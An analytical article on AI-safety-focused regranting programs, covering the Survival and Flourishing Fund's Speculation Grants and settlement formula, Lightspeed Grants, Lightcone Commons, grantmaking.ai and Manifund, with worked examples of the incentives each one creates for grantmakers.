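In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. Under the evaluators' curves, that $50,000 has a first-dollar value of $33,000. Tallinn sets aside three times the combined first-dollar value of all the grants, so the normalizer is 3 and Alice's grant settles at $99,000. Alice's new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

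A Speculator's budget grows if *n* × *v* is more than *Y*, or equivalently, if *v* ÷ *Y* is above the break-even point of 1 ÷ *n*. With a normalizer of 3, a grant needs a first-dollar value of more than about 33 cents per dollar to increase the budget. Alice's grant was worth 66 cents per dollar. If it had been worth half as much, the final budget would have been $199,500, almost exactly what Alice started with.

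How demanding this is depends on how much Tallinn sets aside. Suppose there are three grants of $50,000 each, with first-dollar values of $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000:

| Set aside by Tallinn | Normalizer | Break-even value per dollar | Best grant settles at | Middle grant | Weakest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 1 | $1.00 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| $150,000 | 1.67 | $0.60 | $66,667 | $50,000 | $33,333 |
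| $270,000 | 3 | $0.33 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |

With $90,000, every budget shrinks. With $270,000, even the Speculator who made the weakest grant comes out ahead.

In the middle row, Tallinn sets aside exactly what the three Speculators granted, so one Speculator can gain only if another loses. A grant then breaks even if it is worth the average, 60 cents per dollar granted. A Speculator's result also depends on the other Speculators' choices. If the other two grants had each been worth $45,000, the grant worth $40,000 would have settled at only about $46,000, leaving its Speculator slightly worse off.

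The normalizer of 3 is only an example, and the fund does not seem to have published the values it actually uses. Average budgets are two and a half times what they were in 2022, which suggests that the later evaluations have tended to raise them, though Tallinn may instead have added money.

The formula also favors small grants. If a project's first dollar is worth 90 cents and the value of further dollars falls steadily to nothing at $300,000, a $30,000 grant would be worth about 86 cents per dollar and a $200,000 grant would be worth 60 cents per dollar. A Speculator who wants a bigger budget would therefore do better to give the first $30,000 to each of several good projects before giving $200,000 to any of them.

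It is less clear what happens when several Speculators fund the same project, since only one of them can have provided its first and most valuable dollars. For example, the first published list of Speculation Grants includes three separate grants to the Effective Institutions Project, and in 2025 the Secure AI Project received $520,000, more than a typical Speculator's whole budget.

### Earlier money or more money

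The fund counts a Speculation Grant as an advance on the main round's recommendation, so a project's total is the larger of the two amounts. A project with a $50,000 advance and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the project gets nothing more but keeps its $50,000.

When *Z* is at least as large as *Y*, the Speculator has made the money arrive sooner but has not increased the total. This was usually the case in 2025. Of the round's 88 recommendations, 82 list a Speculation Grant, and these advances total $7.67 million. In 75 of the 82 cases, the evaluators recommended at least as much as the Speculators had given. In the other seven, the Speculators had given a combined $590,000 more than the evaluators later recommended, about 8% of the total advanced.

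These figures probably overstate how closely the Speculators agreed with the evaluators, because the list contains only projects that the round recommended. If a Speculator gave $100,000 to a project that the evaluators thought should get nothing, the grant would not appear there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported a larger gap in an earlier round that it combined with Lightspeed Grants, a related program. About $2.5 million of the $21.3 million total went beyond what the round had recommended, though this included a grant that Tallinn made to MIT.

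Receiving money several months early can be very valuable, but settlement doesn't measure this. It pays the Speculator according to how useful the evaluators think the money is, regardless of whether the project badly needed it in May or could have waited until the end of the year.

The safest way to build up a budget is therefore to give early money to organizations that the evaluators already like. In 2025 an AI policy center at RAND, a large research organization, received $490,000 before a $1.02 million recommendation. RAND may well have needed the money quickly, but whoever approved the grant would have received the same budget adjustment if it had not.

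Speculators can often guess what the evaluators will like. Of the nine people the Survival and Flourishing Fund named as evaluators in 2025, five were on its February 2025 list of Speculators. The software excludes an evaluator's opinions only when valuing that person's own grants, so a group of friends with similar views could still rate each other's choices highly without intending to cheat.

Reputation gives Speculators another reason to stay close to the evaluators' opinions. The fund warns that if evaluators in the round rate an early grant poorly, the reputations of both the grantee and the Speculator can suffer.

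### Unusual bets

Although regranting is meant to reach projects that central grantmakers overlook, settlement makes Speculators pay for disagreeing with a central group of evaluators.

Suppose one Speculator gives $50,000 to an organization the evaluators admire, and they put the grant's first-dollar value at $45,000. A second gives $50,000 to an unknown researcher with a strange idea, and the evaluators put that grant's value at $10,000. With a normalizer of 3, the first grant is credited at $135,000 and the second at $30,000. The first Speculator's budget grows by $85,000 for speeding up a grant that was probably coming anyway. The second's shrinks by $20,000, even though this may be the only grant that changed what the grantee could do.

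The fund replies that Speculators can spend some or all of their budgets on things the S-Process is unlikely to value: "It's up to Alice to decide how and what to prioritize." They don't have to win over the evaluators before making a grant, but grants that the evaluators value at less than their cost shrink a Speculator's later budget. Over time, people who agree with the evaluators control more and more of the money. If two Speculators each start with $400,000 and spend half their budgets before each round, one whose grants settle at 1.2 times their cost will have about $532,000 after three rounds, while one whose grants settle at half their cost will have about $169,000.

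If the evaluators are right, the program works as it should, because a Speculator with poor judgment gradually loses budget and no one has to dismiss a volunteer. But budgets are adjusted after the next main round, when the evaluators usually cannot know yet whether a grant has succeeded. For most research grants, the evaluation is therefore a second opinion from people who have had a few more months to think.

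The S-Process makes it easier for unusual grants to receive a favorable later evaluation. The evaluators change from round to round, so a Speculator cannot cater to one person's taste for long. The Speculator also does not need to convince the whole group, because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project recommended. Ovelle Bio received $305,000 from Speculators and was later recommended for more than twice that amount in the round, despite the public objections.

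Some other bets did worse. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 early but a later recommendation of only $85,000 in the round. The Vitalism Charity Project received $340,000 and a recommendation of $220,000. Even so, the Speculators may not have lost much of their budgets at settlement. Suppose the institute's first $85,000 counted at full value and the rest of the advance counted for nothing. The grant would be worth 36 cents per dollar, and with a normalizer of 3 it would settle at $255,000, slightly more than it had cost. A real grant would probably score lower, but the formula can still be generous to weak grants when Tallinn sets aside a lot of money.

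Not all of the first Speculators tried to guess what AI safety evaluators would want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list has 24 grants worth about $1.7 million. It includes $340,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, but also $30,000 each for a mathematics circle in Oregon and a science high school in Maine, and $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that the grants might not match its long-term vision, because individuals rather than a committee had chosen them.

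Settlement could also reward some gambles that nobody should take, because its formula has no obvious way to give a grant a value below zero. If a project turns out to be harmful, the Speculator loses only the amount of the grant, the same as if the money had been wasted, however much harm the project does.

The upside can be very large because all the grants share one pot. Suppose Speculators make ten grants of $50,000, one of them to a dangerous project, and Tallinn sets aside $1 million to settle them. The evaluators have a 10% chance of judging each dollar to the dangerous project worth a hundred times as much as a dollar to any of the others, and a 90% chance of judging the project harmful and giving it no value. If they value it highly, its dollars become the standard for $1, and the other nine grants shrink to a first-dollar value of $500 each. The dangerous grant then receives about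 $917,000 of the $1 million. A 10% chance of that is worth nearly $92,000 to the Speculator, and the grant cost $50,000. The bet therefore makes sense for the Speculator's budget even if the project would do far more harm than good on average.

This is an extreme case, and the program has protections besides the settlement formula. A Speculator's approval is formally only a suggestion, which the fund can refuse, and the other Speculators are supposed to hear about each grant. But both protections depend on somebody noticing the danger and objecting.

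### A ticket to the main round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses Speculation Grants to filter applications for its main round, guaranteeing consideration only to those that have received one. Speculators can keep approving grants for two weeks after the application deadline, so the 2026 cutoff was May 6. Evaluators are supposed to look at every application, but they only have to review the ones with a Speculation Grant. They can add an application that no Speculator supported, but rarely do.

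The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so few projects reach evaluation by another route. The figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting one, because an applicant whom every Speculator turned down would usually not be evaluated and so would not be counted.

An early grant can therefore be worth far more to a project than getting some money a few months sooner. In 2025, The Future Society received $10,000 from a Speculator and then a recommendation of $336,000 in that year's round. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $20,000 and then a recommendation of $783,000. Each might have found another Speculator to admit it to the round, but otherwise it would probably have received nothing from the round.

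The grant sizes suggest that Speculators often make grants to get projects into the round. Half of the 82 advances in 2025 were for $40,000 or less, and seven were for exactly $10,000, which is very little for an organization with several employees. By giving $10,000 to each, a typical Speculator could let 40 projects into the round with one budget. If the evaluators dislike one of them, the Speculator loses at most $10,000.

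Settlement rewards this kind of work poorly, though, because the formula doesn't include any credit for discovering a project. With a normalizer of 3, a $10,000 grant can return at most $30,000, even if it leads the evaluators to discover a project and give it $1 million. A $490,000 grant to a famous organization could return up to $1.47 million. A Speculator who finds an excellent unknown project can still earn more by giving it a larger grant.

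Using Speculators as gatekeepers spares the evaluators many weak applications, and the filter is fairly generous because an applicant needs to persuade only one of about 40 Speculators. This arrangement also gives Speculators influence over much more money than they grant. In 2025 they advanced $7.67 million, but nearly all of the $34.33 million recommended in that round went to projects that a Speculator had first let in.

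### The 2026 round

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, joined Tallinn as a second donor in the 2026 main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but later expected to distribute $63.64 million. Manifund reports that Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the recommendations and Moskovitz $29 million. Under the February 2025 settlement rules, only Tallinn's part of a round affects Speculators' budgets, because the software removes other donors before it values the grants. If those rules still apply, a Speculator earns no credit for finding a project that only Moskovitz wants to fund.

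In September Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, wrote that the 2026 round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had not gone ahead with some grants that evaluators recommended, even when the algorithm had recommended them too. It had also asked a panel of nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were in dispute. The company later said that the panel had no power to approve or veto anything, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested otherwise.

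On October 3, three days after publishing the results, the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In a statement quoted by Manifund, the fund said that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. The fund's list of 2026 recommendations no longer includes Wentworth.

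The fund could cancel only what it had not yet paid, so a larger advance left less to cancel. In the 2025 round, Wentworth had received $200,000 early out of a final $258,000, so canceling the rest would have affected only $58,000. It is also unclear how a Speculation Grant would affect the Speculator's budget if the fund later withdrew its recommendation. The evaluators' valuations would still exist, so under the published formula the Speculator could still receive a larger budget for having made the grant.

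## Speed-focused rounds: Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai

In June 2023 Oliver Habryka, who had helped build the S-Process software, set out to run a grant round like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's in about two months. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The program, Lightspeed Grants, recommended almost twice as much money as planned and never ran again. In 2026 Habryka launched a successor, Lightcone Commons, and a different team held a $1 million round on a new site called grantmaking.ai. All three are open calls that include some regranting.

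### Slow answers and cautious donors

Habryka had been a grantmaker for more than five years, at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought the process served applicants poorly. Many waited months without hearing anything. Someone with an idea for a month-long experiment could easily spend longer waiting for the money than doing the work. Donors delayed decisions further by waiting to see whether others would pay first, which Habryka called "donor-chicken".

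The complaint about slow answers matched some applicants' experience, but not the typical applicant's. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, gave a median response time of 29 days since January 2022. Half of the fund's applicants therefore got an answer faster than Lightspeed promised in its main round. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, though, and applications to the fund had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

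Lightspeed's application was supposed to take one or two hours. Applicants could request from $5,000 to $5 million and didn't need charitable status, because Hack Club Bank could act as their fiscal sponsor. Lightcone also held weekly video calls where applicants who tended to procrastinate could fill in the form together.

Lightcone promised applicants to the main round an answer in 30 to 60 days. About five evaluators would value the projects, and the S-Process would divide the money, most of it from Jaan Tallinn. Donors could read the evaluations before deciding how much to give. Applicants who needed a faster answer could request a venture grant, which one person could approve alone, and expect a decision within 14 days. Lightcone had no venture grantors yet, so it let the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators use their existing budgets for these grants. A member of the LessWrong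 team thought the name Lightspeed should be kept for programs that pay within a day.

### What applicants got

One commenter on the launch post asked why anyone should believe the deadlines. The commenter wrote that effective altruism organizations often promised to get back to people and then didn't, and seemed willing to accept the effect on applicants' mental health. Habryka called this "a pretty fair criticism" but said the August date for the main round was safe because the evaluation schedule depended on it. Habryka also expected to keep the 14-day promise, but with "a lot of uncertainty" about whether this would mean rejecting a lot of people. A funder can always meet a deadline by rejecting applications, so the fast option guaranteed much less than it seemed to.

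More than 200 people applied for both a venture grant and the main round. On July 29, over three weeks after applications had closed, Lightcone emailed all of them to say that the venture grant period was over and any money would now come from the main round. Habryka later wrote that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant, but the email reads more like the first clear notice some of them had received. Lightcone does not seem to have published the number of venture grants, so it is hard to tell how many people the fast option helped.

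The main round kept closer to its schedule. According to Habryka, decisions went out on the deadline or a week or two after it. The July email had given August 14 as the likely decision date, less than six weeks after the last applications but slightly more than the promised 60 days after the first. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria for disease, was still waiting months later. Habryka found that an email sent on August 8 had bounced.

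Another commenter thought Lightspeed had handled this much better than the Long-Term Future Fund. The commenter judged funders by how far they overran their promised dates rather than by the total wait. That seems a sensible standard for applicants who have to decide whether to renew a lease or accept another job.

Lightspeed had planned to give away $5 million. Its final recommendations totaled $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published the results alongside its own. The fund's round that season, with a different group of evaluators, recommended $9.16 million.

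Lightspeed recommended about $5.7 million in a first batch of grants and $4 million in a second. Of the 95 recipients, 27 appear only in the second batch. These are probably the applicants Habryka says Lightcone first rejected, then funded when more money arrived. About $450,000 of the second batch went to four organizations that had already received larger Speculation Grants, so it did not increase what they got. The round therefore provided about $9.2 million in new money.

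### The 95 grants

| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 42 | $0.8M | 9% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 24 | $1.7M | 18% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12 | $1.8M | 18% |
| $200,000 or more | 17 | $5.3M | 55% |

The median grant was about $55,000. The largest was $493,000, for the alignment research group Orthogonal, although the application form allowed requests of up to $5 million. The two smallest were $1,000 each.

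Roughly half of the grants, accounting for about 40% of the money, are listed under an individual's name. Many paid for research. Seven, worth about $410,000 in total, were for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The evaluators also backed advocacy, including three grants totaling $139,000 to people and groups campaigning for a pause in AI development, and $404,200 for a project on AI safety litigation. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000, all from the second batch. A few choices were odder, such as $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition and $16,800 for a project on the replication crisis in science.

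In 68 of the 95 entries, the purpose field contains only "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement." Those 68 grants add up to $4.7 million, nearly half of the total. A donor considering whether to fund another round would have had no easy way to find out what Freestyle Research, for example, planned to do with its $96,000.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka later described the round's costs. Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each, or about 1% of the money recommended. The larger cost was roughly eight months of staff time, much of it from Habryka, who took no salary but valued that work at around $700,000 a year to the organization. At that rate for all eight months, the whole round would have cost about $570,000, or 6% of the money it moved. At a more ordinary $150,000 a year, it would have cost about $200,000, or 2%.

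Habryka thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to start again. That is 5% of the amount Lightspeed recommended in grants and 10% of the $5 million originally planned. Reading applications and building software cost about the same regardless of how much donors give, so a smaller round costs more to run per dollar granted.

Lightcone had more success finding donors for the grants than funding for the work of making them. Open Philanthropy said it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and Habryka wrote that this support also disappeared soon afterward. Meanwhile, FTX was suing Lightcone, and Habryka said that giving away millions of dollars "didn't combine very well" with the lawsuit. A donor might hesitate to send money through an organization that could soon owe a large sum to FTX's creditors.

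### Lightcone Commons

Habryka told Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, that the second attempt came about because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations during its 2026 round. About 25 groups that had expected early money had to wait, and Habryka guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was held up. A Speculator's independence thus depends heavily on the program operator, which can block a whole category of grants mid-round.

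Habryka also thought that one main round a year was too slow, that the application was needlessly confusing, and that it made no sense to ask every evaluator to look at every proposal. Lightspeed had tried to attract applicants by offering them a better experience, whereas the new platform would concentrate on donors.

Habryka (2026) announced the Lightcone Commons platform in July. Donors can join without committing any money, read the applications and see which grants would result if they followed a particular evaluator. They decide how much to give only at the end. Once a donor confirms a final amount, the money must go out within two months, and anyone who fails to pay is barred from future rounds. No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant, although Lightcone can refuse to process a payment itself.

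Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $9 million to give and another has $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 toward a $100,000 grant. This gives donors less reason to wait for one another, but Tallinn still offered $10 million only if others put in the same amount. The first tentative list had at least $14.3 million from other donors, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had dropped out and everyone else had given only the minimum listed, their total would have fallen just short of $10 million, and Tallinn might not have contributed.

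A donor who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours. Habryka suggests about ten hours for a donor choosing among the platform's evaluators, and 50 for one picking projects directly. Applicants must complete four sections, and they no longer need a Speculation Grant to be considered on equal terms. Evaluators can ignore fields they know nothing about.

The platform charges donors a 5% fee on top of each grant, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose advice the donor followed. Donors who give a lot get a discount. The first round is expected to distribute about $45 million. At full rates, Lightcone would receive $1.35 million, well above the $500,000 a year that Habryka had wanted for Lightspeed. The fee could solve the problem that ended Lightspeed if donors keep using the platform.

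The evaluators' 2% of $45 million would be $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed by November. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator will need at least 60 to 80 hours for a first round. The real payments will be lower because of discounts and because some donors choose projects themselves. Lightspeed's evaluators got $20,000 whatever they recommended, while Commons evaluators earn more when donors give more on their advice. This should encourage them to explain their recommendations well, but it also gives them a reason to tell large donors what those donors want to hear.

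### Direct grantors

Like Lightspeed, the platform can pay some people early. A donor can give a budget to a "direct grantor," who makes grants alone without waiting for the round. The donor chooses whether to review each grant, have Lightcone's staff run through a simple checklist, or have the money sent immediately. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round but wants most successful applicants to eventually get some of their money within a week or two.

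When the next round allocates money to the same project, the first dollars repay the grantor's budget instead of going to the project. For example, a grantor with a budget of $100,000 might give $20,000 to each of four projects, leaving $20,000:

| The round allocates | Grantor gets back | Project gets in addition |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | Nothing |
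| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The grantor ends up with $72,000. If the round allocates nothing to a project, the project keeps the money and the full amount comes out of the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages donors to repay part of the cost of a near miss and to give bigger budgets to grantors whose choices the evaluators rate highly, but donors don't have to do either.

A direct grantor's budget therefore mainly limits how much they can give to projects that the round turns down. With a budget of $100,000, a grantor who gets back 90 cents of every dollar could give away $1 million in total, while one who gets back half could give away $200,000. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's settlement formula, the rule favors people who can predict the evaluators' choices, but the reward is smaller because a direct grantor automatically gets back at most what they gave.

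The repayment rule's effect on donors is more original. Normally, the first donor to fund a project pays the full amount, so donors wait. Under the rule, if a direct grantor gives $30,000 of one donor's money to a project that three equally large donors later want to fund, each of the three contributes $10,000 in the round, and the first donor's grant budget gets its $30,000 back. The project gets its money months earlier, and the donor who acted first pays no more than the others. This works only if evaluators rank the project as though it hadn't received the early grant. If they treat it as already funded, the first donor isn't repaid.

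### The first Commons round

Applications closed on August 23, 2026, and recommendations were due around October 23. According to Manifund, Lightcone had not published a total or a list of grantees by November 1, but at least some applicants had heard back. Manifold Markets announced that it would receive $275,000.

The expected $45 million is more than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka predicted in July, and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in all of 2025.

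When the platform launched, a commenter calculated that applicants could wait two to five months for a decision, which seemed slow for a new funder in 2026. Habryka replied that the long wait applied only to the first round, and that he hoped monthly rounds would later bring the average down to two or three weeks. The platform now aims for a round every month, with the second closing in mid-December. But it stops accepting applications three weeks before each round ends, so even with monthly rounds, people would wait between three and about seven weeks, or five on average. To reach the average Habryka hoped for, Lightcone would also have to shorten the evaluation period or make many more direct grants.

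### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Some of the money in the first round came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was shutting down. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of a little over $40,000. It had been the obvious place for a researcher without an employer to apply. Lightspeed had given it $197,659 in 2023.

Its grantmaking had shrunk sharply before it closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, it gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million, across 20 grants, in 2025. The departing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Such grants are awkward for a charity to make, but they are largely why small grantmakers exist.

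The fund set aside about $2.8 million for people who had already applied and for other longtermist projects, mostly through the first Commons round. Lightcone imported the applications and waived its fee. Several former managers plan to keep making grants part-time on Commons and through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which contributed about $2 million of its own. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and is a Commons evaluator.

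About $900,000 more went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. At its launch, the fund refused to promise a response time until it was sure it could meet one. It now says six to eight weeks and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. None of its grants were public by November 1. The typical applicant now probably waits longer than the 29 days that was normal at the old fund three years earlier.

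Bringing so many funders onto one platform saves applicants from writing the same proposal several times, but it may also give them fewer independent chances. In 2023 Habryka encouraged people to apply to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because no evaluator was working on both. Commons now combines money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and two grantmaking funds, and Lundin is also one of its evaluators. One enthusiastic evaluator can still be enough, but an applicant whom all 15 overlook loses several possible funders at once.

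### grantmaking.ai

The grantmaking.ai team began with the problem of finding projects. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database where AI safety projects would post their funding needs and reviewers would explain which ones they liked. Matt Brooks, who leads the site's development, argued that big funders struggle to evaluate small requests cheaply and that new donors rarely hear about them. A first grant round would test the idea and fill the database. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, funded the round, and Manifund handled the payments.

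The grantmaking.ai round opened on June 29 with $1 million for grants of between $5,000 and $50,000. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, promised priority to anyone who applied by July 13 and aimed to finish by July 28. The open call brought in many more proposals but no new judges, since all three reviewers were Manifund regrantors who could already fund projects from their Manifund budgets. They were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the AI safety training program MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader.

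To find regrantors, the team set aside $100,000 in regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other people's applications. Brooks had suggested in April that good public reviewers might eventually become regrantors. This approach is promising because an operator can read someone's judgments before trusting them with money. However, a commenter named Ethan Cole worried that reviewers would follow the first few opinions or favor well-known names, and proposed collecting their initial views in private. Brooks agreed with the concern. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

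The round closed in July, so the team seems to have kept to its schedule. Manifund gives the results:

| | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

The average grant was about $30,300, so funding all 91 endorsed projects at that size would have cost around $2.8 million. Makiievskyi had written in early July that there seemed to be plenty of funding and not enough great applicants. The results don't necessarily contradict this, because a reviewer might endorse a project without thinking it great, and some projects may have found money elsewhere. But if most of the endorsements were serious, reviewers found dozens of worthwhile small projects that the round could not afford. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the site, which gave some of these projects another chance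 within weeks.

One commenter, who worked on AI safety as a volunteer, pointed out that a $5,000 grant would make no difference to someone with a full-time job, who would need enough to leave it, and that several donors might each be willing to give only part of that amount. The commenter wanted donors to be able to make pledges that took effect only if the total was high enough. Brooks suggested asking for the whole amount, say $30,000 for six months, and accepting that the result would be all or nothing. This was reasonable for a round with a single budget, but it would not help a site trying to bring many donors together.

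The team scaled back its plans for openness slightly between April and June. Brooks first promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public. When the round opened, applicants could keep sensitive details private, and donors could ask for access to reviewers' private comments. Brooks had acknowledged in April that public criticism could hurt people and projects, and that a public site might become a popularity contest. The terms in Manifund's *grantmaking ai* require grantees to post public progress updates every quarter, so these 33 projects should eventually be easier to follow than most of Lightspeed's 95.

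Brooks had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, the team wrote that it had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to settle its plans. By November 1 it had not announced a second round.

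## Manifund: regranting with every grant published

The three reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round already had Manifund budgets, and anyone who wondered about their judgment could look up what they had funded. Manifund has published its regrants since the program began in July 2023. Each has a public page that lists the regrantor, the recipient and the amount, and where the regrantor is expected to explain the choice. The Future Fund had kept even its list of regrantors private.

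### From proposal to payment

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, where regrantors and ordinary donors can ask questions in the comments and offer money. A regrantor can also talk with someone privately first, whoever makes the approach, and post the project afterward. In 2023 Ethan Perez, who was supervising a group of junior AI safety researchers, told the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner that the group was short of computing power. Aschenbrenner offered $200,000 a couple of days later and another $200,000 two months after that, after seeing the group's progress.

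In its review of 2023, Manifund wrote that regrantors generally preferred projects they started themselves. Yet they started only 16 of that year's 54 grants. Most of the others presumably came from the 150 proposals posted on the site. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, spent half of a personal regranting budget on such proposals.

The regrantor's explanation can follow a set form. On the page for Manifund's *Falcon Fund*, for example, regrantor Marcus Abramovitch explained a $20,000 grant in 2026 to write training data that would help AI models reason well about animal welfare. He described the team, said what other funding it had, explained the amount and declared no conflicts of interest. The form also covers the donor's main reservations, and Abramovitch wrote that the work was unlikely to affect models much, at least at that scale.

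Manifund's staff then screen the grant. They turn down donations to political campaigns and nearly all lobbying, and they check companies more carefully than charities or individuals. Manifund used to let regrantors give to their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. It now allows this only in certain circumstances and generally forbids regrantors to pay their own salaries. It also used to promise to "strongly defer" to regrantors, but now expects that staff will "often defer."

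Regrantors can deal with some conflicts of interest themselves. In 2023 Joel Becker knew of a team preparing a biosecurity proposal for the British government but had a conflict. Becker passed the project to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700 so that the team could meet an October deadline.

Manifund publishes the grants that pass its screening but does not seem to have published how many it has vetoed, so it is hard to tell how strict the staff are.

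Once the staff approve a grant and the recipient signs the agreement, the recipient can withdraw the money. At launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, it could make a bank transfer less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation when necessary.

Manifund has no private version of this process. In its rules, it refers people whose projects cannot be public to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. That advice has become less useful because the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the names of its grantees. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, leaves some grants off its public lists, but it finds most of its grantees itself.

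### Budgets and donors since 2023

| Program | Source of the money | Regrantors | Typical budgets | Amount granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.5M from one anonymous donor, plus about $400,000 from Manifund | 16 | 5 of up to $400,000, 11 of about $50,000 | About $1.9M |
| 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Roughly $1.2M |
| 2025 | $2.25M from donors Manifund did not name | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0M by June 2026 |
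| 2026 | Appeal for $2M to $5M | 10 to 35 planned | $50,000 to $200,000 | No total announced |

The anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D," had liked the Future Fund's program and wanted to pay for something similar. When Manifund met D in May 2023, it had just built a website for a small round of forecasting grants. It could also use a charity that Manifold Markets had created in 2022 so that users could turn play money into donations. D chose the five regrantors with the largest budgets. Manifund thought five was too few and added others with about $50,000 each. Most of that money came from a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, like Manifund, used part-time evaluators to allocate its money.

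The regrantors D chose were well-known people with little time, and Manifund concluded that a $400,000 budget was too small to make them search actively for projects. The exception was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who made nine grants and received a larger budget as a result. The regrantors with small budgets made more grants and talked to one another more. Manifund rewarded two of them within about a month of the launch by raising their budgets by $50,000 each, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

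Two weeks before the end of 2023, much of D's money was still unspent. Then Hubinger and two other regrantors recommended so many grants that Manifund ran out of money and had to refuse two it would otherwise have approved. It apologized to the applicants and blamed the rush partly on budgets that expired at the end of the year.

Another cause may be that the budgets, five of $400,000 and eleven of $50,000, added up to $2.55 million, while the two pools held only about $1.8 million. Manifund had set the small budgets expecting some regrantors to be inactive. This keeps money from sitting idle, but it also means that a regrantor can offer a grant that Manifund cannot pay. In 2025, however, Manifund told donors that regrantors could make offers "knowing that they have the money to back their promises."

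There is little public information about 2024. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a ledger of every regrant, puts the total at $5.1 million. Subtracting the $2.0 million from the 2025 program and the roughly $1.9 million that regrantors gave in 2023 leaves about $1.2 million for the fifteen months up to March 2025. That may overstate the 2024 program, because it probably includes $190,000 that Dan Hendrycks, one of D's regrantors, gave in January 2024 and that could have come from the previous year's budget.

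The 2025 program was larger and ran more smoothly. Manifund had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors, and between April 2025 and June 2026 the regrantors spent nearly all of the $2.1 million available to them.

For 2026, Manifund described two possible programs. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and keep the rest for those who were making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each, leaving $1 million for increases. A follow-up post, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, changed the cheaper plan. It named 34 people, not all of whom had agreed. With $2 million, Manifund would like to give each of them $50,000, or $1.7 million in total. Halving the starting budgets and more than doubling the number of people fits the theory that a regrantor's first few grants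 are the best, but it leaves Manifund with far more people to support and much less money to increase the budgets of those who do well.

Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its own costs, the same rate Lightcone Commons charges. On a $2 million program that is $100,000, which would barely pay for one of its roughly two full-time staff. The program therefore depends on Manifund's other work and on donors who support the organization directly.

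In 2023 Manifund also lent $300,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and $300,000 to AltX, a trading firm belonging to Abramovitch, who was a Manifund regrantor at the time. Both loans were profitable, but lending a charity's money to a regrantor's trading firm creates at least as serious a conflict of interest as letting a regrantor fund a project they advise.

### What publication is for

Other funders can use a regrantor's published reasons to decide whether to give. A regrantor's public support also helps the recipient raise money and hire people. Over time, the published grants should show which regrantors have good judgment, so donors know whom to trust with the next budget.

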